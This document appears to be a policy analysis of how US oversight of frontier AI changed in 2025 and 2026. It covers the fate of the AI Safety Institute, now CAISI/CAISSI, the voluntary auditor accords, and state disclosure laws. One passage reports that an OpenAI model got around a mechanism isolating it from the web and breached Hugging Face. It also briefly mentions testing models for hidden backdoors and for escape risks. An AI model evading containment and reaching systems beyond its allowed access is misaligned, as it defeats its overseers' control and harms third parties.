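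The accord had no deadlines until December, when SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to some. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its safety team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the White House said the companies will "aim" to hold a board committee meeting by then, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

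An outside auditor could catch things that Biden's reporting duty would have missed, since BIS planned to rely on companies' own reports. But the auditor reports to the company's own board. A recent case that Deutscher mentions shows why this matters. In August, OpenAI disclosed that a model had got around an internal mechanism meant to isolate it from the web, but only after the model had breached another AI company, Hugging Face.

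| Measure | Who is covered | Trigger | What they disclose | To whom | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, 2023 to January 2025 | Developers of the largest models; owners of large clusters | More than 10²⁶ training operations, planned or done; lower for biological models; a separate limit for clusters | Training plans, security, control of weights, red-team results, cluster locations | Commerce Department, in confidence | Yes |
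| California SB 53, since January 2026 | Frontier developers, with more duties for large ones | More than 10²⁶ training operations; a new release or a critical incident | Safety framework, risk summaries, incidents within 15 days | The public; incidents to a state office | Yes |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Meeting the size test; a critical incident | Safety framework, incidents within 72 hours | The public; incidents to the state | Yes |
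| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers | A yearly audit, from 2028 | Evidence for the audit | Independent auditor | Yes |
| Order of 2 June 2026 | Developers of "covered frontier models" | Classified designation | Access to the model, up to 30 days before release to partners | Federal government | No |
| Accord of 29 September 2026 | Six companies | Signing the accord | Evidence that safety controls work | External auditor and the company's board | No |

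The biggest remaining gap is before and during training. Under the proposed rule, BIS could have learned of a training run months before it began, along with where the computers were and how the company planned to protect the weights from theft. The June order applies only once a model is finished or nearly finished. That may be early enough to fix software flaws before criminals can use the model to find them, but it is too late to improve security during training. The government may also never ask to see a powerful model that a company keeps for its own use.

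## The capacity of the US AI Safety Institute

A company's report contains only what the company found and chose to include. To check it, the government needs people who can test the model themselves, and the Commerce Department had gathered such people in the US AI Safety Institute (AISI). Safety groups cared more about this small team than about most of what Executive Order 14110 had started. Finished studies remain available after a revocation, but testing has to continue because last year's results reveal little about this year's models.

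AISI had about 30 employees in Washington and San Francisco in January 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Role of AI Safety Institute Uncertain After Trump Repeals EO* (2025). It had recruited computer scientists and cybersecurity experts from places such as Stanford and MIT, who mainly assessed the risks of AI to public safety and national security. Its director, Elizabeth Kelly, announced in early February that she was leaving. Meyer (2025), in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency*, quotes her as writing that no other group in the federal government had "the technical skill or subject matter expertise to match AISI." Kelly was describing her own institute, but Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) also considered AISI the main federal body for testing and understanding frontier models, so it expected a vacuum if Trump simply eliminated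 the institute.

AISI had allies in industry too. During the previous Congress, ARI and ITI, a technology trade association, led a coalition of more than 45 groups that wanted Congress to authorize the institute in law. Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon and Palantir supported the effort, as did universities, nonprofits and research laboratories, and lawmakers from both parties sponsored bills. The companies' support suggests that AISI was not a burden on them. It could not compel them to do anything, and it gave them a say in standards that their customers might come to expect.

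### The planned cuts of February 2025

On 19 February 2025, a month after the revocation, reporters learned that NIST was preparing to fire up to 500 of its roughly 3,400 employees. The cuts would target employees still on probation, which usually covers the first year in a federal job. Most of AISI's staff were on probation because the institute was little more than a year old. Axios' *NIST prepares to cut AI Safety Institute, CHIPS staff* (2025) described the institute as already "gutted," but Bloomberg Government's *Trump Team Plans Mass Firings at Key Agency for AI and Chips* (2025) cited people who said officials had not yet decided how many to fire.

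Jason Green-Lowe, executive director of the Center for AI Policy, told Meyer that the cuts would deprive the country "of the eyes and ears we need" to notice when AI was likely to create nuclear and biological risks. He thought they would save a trivial amount of money and do immense harm to national security. ARI's president, Brad Carson, called cutting costs at NIST "a gift to China." Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy & Technology did not believe closing AISI would help American AI companies compete, and thought it would set back work on the safety of AI tools. She described the institute's role as "basic, commonsense" coordination for the whole industry.

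All three organizations had responded mildly to the revocation or passed no judgement on it. Their alarm a month later was about a staffing plan, so it doesn't count as opposition to the revocation.

Green-Lowe exaggerated when he called AISI "the only office protecting us against catastrophe." Other agencies also work on weapons and cyberattacks, and the National Security Agency later took over part of the job of assessing models. But the Commerce Department's testers worked with AI companies through AISI, and a team like that is hard to rebuild. Axios (2025) pointed out in March that fired technologists can find plenty of work in the private sector and may not want to come back.

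A former senior Commerce official who had worked closely with AISI told Axios (2025) that the administration's aversion to the word "safety" might do no harm in the short term, but that losing sight of what the most powerful models could do would be dangerous later.

The critics also had some reason to hope that the new Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, would protect the institute. At his confirmation hearing three weeks earlier, he had called NIST "an essential hub of knowledge" and said he wanted the world to follow American AI standards. Green-Lowe asked him to explain publicly how he would protect the department's AI work from broad budget cuts.

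### How many people left

On 3 March the Commerce Department fired 73 probationary employees at NIST, about a seventh of the number reporters had expected. Axios reported that 42 worked in the offices that run the CHIPS program, which subsidizes semiconductor manufacturing, and that none of the 73 were technical staff. If so, at most 31 could have come from AISI, and none of them tested models.

Nextgov's *NIST fires over 70 probationary employees* (2025) gave the same totals but described the 42 as people hired under provisions of the CHIPS and Science Act. Those provisions let NIST recruit scientists and engineers in several critical fields, so some of the 42 may have worked outside the CHIPS offices. That makes the limit of 31 less certain. Neither outlet gave a separate figure for AISI, and the number of people it lost is still not public.

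Other people left without being fired. Kelly went to Anthropic, and *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, mentions departures but gives no number. A tester who resigns takes as much knowledge as one who is fired, so the small number of firings does not prove that AISI kept its expertise. But the institute kept testing frontier models, which it probably could not have done if most of its technical staff had left.

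### A proposal to give up the institute and keep its work

Eleven days after the firings, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) proposed an "AI Center of Excellence" within NIST. The center would improve the science of measuring AI, test models with their developers, write standards, advise other agencies and work with other countries' AI institutes. IAPS was willing to create it by "restructuring, re-housing, or replacing" AISI, but considered it critical that the government have one "center of gravity" for these jobs. It also wanted the White House to name a single main contact for companies that volunteered their models for testing.

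The proposal suited an administration that disliked AISI's name and was cutting staff across the government. IAPS even recommended specialized skills "rather than headcount," but a team of 30 can test only so many models, however good it is. Putting the testing in one office is easier to defend, because testers for biological and cyber risks need much of the same access to a model, and a company is more likely to cooperate with one office than with five.

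### From AISI to CAISI

In late May, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported on a draft announcement that kept "safety" in the institute's name and left its responsibilities largely the same. The following month, Lutnick chose the name Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) instead. ARI had predicted in January that Trump would at least pick a new name stressing innovation and American leadership.

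"Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards," Lutnick said in a statement quoted in The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026). AISI's standards had been voluntary, so they had not limited anyone. The tasks he gave the center departed from AISI's much less than his language suggested. NIST (2025) told its advisers that month that CAISI would stay within NIST as industry's main government contact for testing and joint research. CAISI would also help write guidelines and make voluntary agreements with developers, according to SSTI, which follows science and technology policy.

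In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie quotes Carson welcoming the "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" and asking lawmakers to give the renamed institute enough resources and authority.

In July 2025 the AI Action Plan put CAISI in charge of national security evaluations of frontier models. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) welcomed this in *The Trump Administration's AI Action Plan*. Trump had now given the center a mandate, six months after revoking the one Biden gave it. IAPS had most of what it had asked for in March, because a single office at NIST still did the work, although no longer under the name AISI.

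The center's focus narrowed. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the center's current web page, describes its subject as "demonstrable risks" and gives cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples. Biden's order had also covered models that might escape human control. The center's staff can still study that danger, but the government no longer names it. Their work now also includes assessing Chinese models for hidden backdoors and comparing them with American ones.

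### The agreements of May 2026

In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI to test some of their models before release. *Trump’s AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the center had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased advanced models. That total may include work from the Biden years, so it is not a count of evaluations since the revocation. But the center clearly had access to unreleased models well into Trump's second term. xAI's agreement was notable because Elon Musk's companies had not joined OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Apple and Meta in signing up to help AISI in early 2024.

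CAISI also agreed to help the General Services Administration evaluate AI models that the government buys, according to NIST. The Center for AI Policy had asked the White House for better testing in procurement a year earlier.

Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) acknowledged that the center had kept testing models, although Axios had expected it to turn from safety to speeding up AI. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Goldman she worried that evaluations would become "another political tool" for the administration. Gary McGraw, who runs an AI security nonprofit, objected that many security risks lie inside models whose workings only their makers can see. A tester who can only send questions to a model may miss a flaw that someone with full access would find.

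### Out of the June order

CAISI's position got worse within weeks. The White House told it to take down the announcement of the agreements while officials worked out a new executive order, a person familiar with the matter told Axios (*How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape*). The order, which Trump signed on 2 June, gave CAISI no role and assigned the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to assess models' cyber abilities and design the voluntary reviews. "CAISI's absence is hard to ignore," said Ilona Cohen, a former Obama administration lawyer. A White House spokesperson responded that many agencies were contributing to Trump's AI agenda, and the Commerce Department declined to comment.

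The order split up the job that IAPS wanted in one place. It had the NSA and its partners judge cyber risks in secret, while CAISI kept the unclassified tests for biological and chemical dangers, along with some cyber testing. There is a case for giving the NSA the cyber work, since it knows more than a standards agency about how foreign hackers operate and can handle classified results.

A week later, the administration told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies carried out the order, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarized in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Republican Senator Ted Budd objected in a letter released on 30 June (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He asked two White House officials to let CAISI publish its research where possible, because it helped the people who build models and tests. He also credited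 the center with showing publicly how Chinese models compare with American ones (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026).

Some publications still appeared despite the pause. The center's web page lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June, after the Journal's story. NIST's news list includes a draft guide to measuring how much AI improves what people can do, open for comment until 22 February 2027, and advice on handling incidents during training and testing. So the Associated Press's statement in November that the center "has stopped publishing its research" was too broad, or soon went out of date. But GLM-5.2 is Chinese, and the guides contain advice rather than test results, so these publications don't show that the center is free to publish bad news about an American model.

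### Staff, money and legal standing at the end of 2026

The center has had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the Commerce Department appointed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, and dismissed him after four days. Unnamed officials told reporters they had not known about the appointment. Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, who had served in the Energy Department during Trump's first term, resigned in July, as Axios' *Trump AI security agency head resigns* (2026) reported. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, has been acting head since then.

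The institute has changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the center's staff to report to it informally. Critics fear that political appointees will soften findings to please AI companies, while others hope that being closer to Trump will bring the center more attention and money. ABC News calls the center "tiny" but gives no headcount to compare with the center's 30 people in January 2025.

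The center receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart. That is very little for an office that has to keep up with several of the world's richest companies. Trump's opponents have complained about this, and according to Goldman, the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, also called CAISI underfunded. But the budget was no bigger under Biden. Congress set aside up to $10 million for AISI in 2024 and the same amount for CAISI in January 2026.

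Congress has come closer to giving the center a basis in law, which ARI's coalition had wanted. On 25 June 2026 the House Science Committee voted unanimously for a bill by Republican Representative Jay Obernolte that would do so and authorize $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that Obernolte called this funding "insufficient." He proposed $100 million, more than the British institute gets, but withdrew the amendment until lawmakers had a better idea of the right amount. He also dropped an attempt to lift a cap on how many top technical experts the center could hire. The bill does not appear to have reached the House floor since, so the center still depends on the Commerce Department's general powers.

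### How much of this followed from the revocation

The revocation in January 2025 left AISI without tasks from the president for six months. It also ended a reporting requirement that could have strengthened voluntary testing. Under Biden's order, a company that refused to let AISI test a model above the threshold would still have had to send the Commerce Department its own red-team results.

The firings had a different cause, which was that the administration was dismissing probationary employees across the government, including at agencies such as the National Park Service that had little to do with Biden's AI policy. At NIST, the CHIPS program lost the most staff even though it was based on an act of Congress. This should worry AISI's supporters, because the law they want would make the center harder to abolish but might not save its staff.

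Critics of the government's ability to carry out the June 2026 order also pointed to staff cuts. Ars Technica's *Trump plan to test AI models has a problem* (2026) blamed DOGE, Musk's cost-cutting team, for gutting the government's security teams. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) listed the "gutting of agencies" among its reasons to doubt that the administration could oversee AI risks.

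The revocation may have made these later decisions easier, since an institute with no presidential tasks is a simpler target. Kelly announced her departure about two weeks after the revocation, though she did not cite it in her farewell. But the timing of CAISI's worst setbacks counts against this explanation. The White House left the center out of the June order and restricted its reports in 2026, well after the Action Plan had given it a new mandate and during an internal fight over who should review powerful models. Biden's order could not have protected the center from a president who wanted to sideline it, because that president could have revoked the order at any time.
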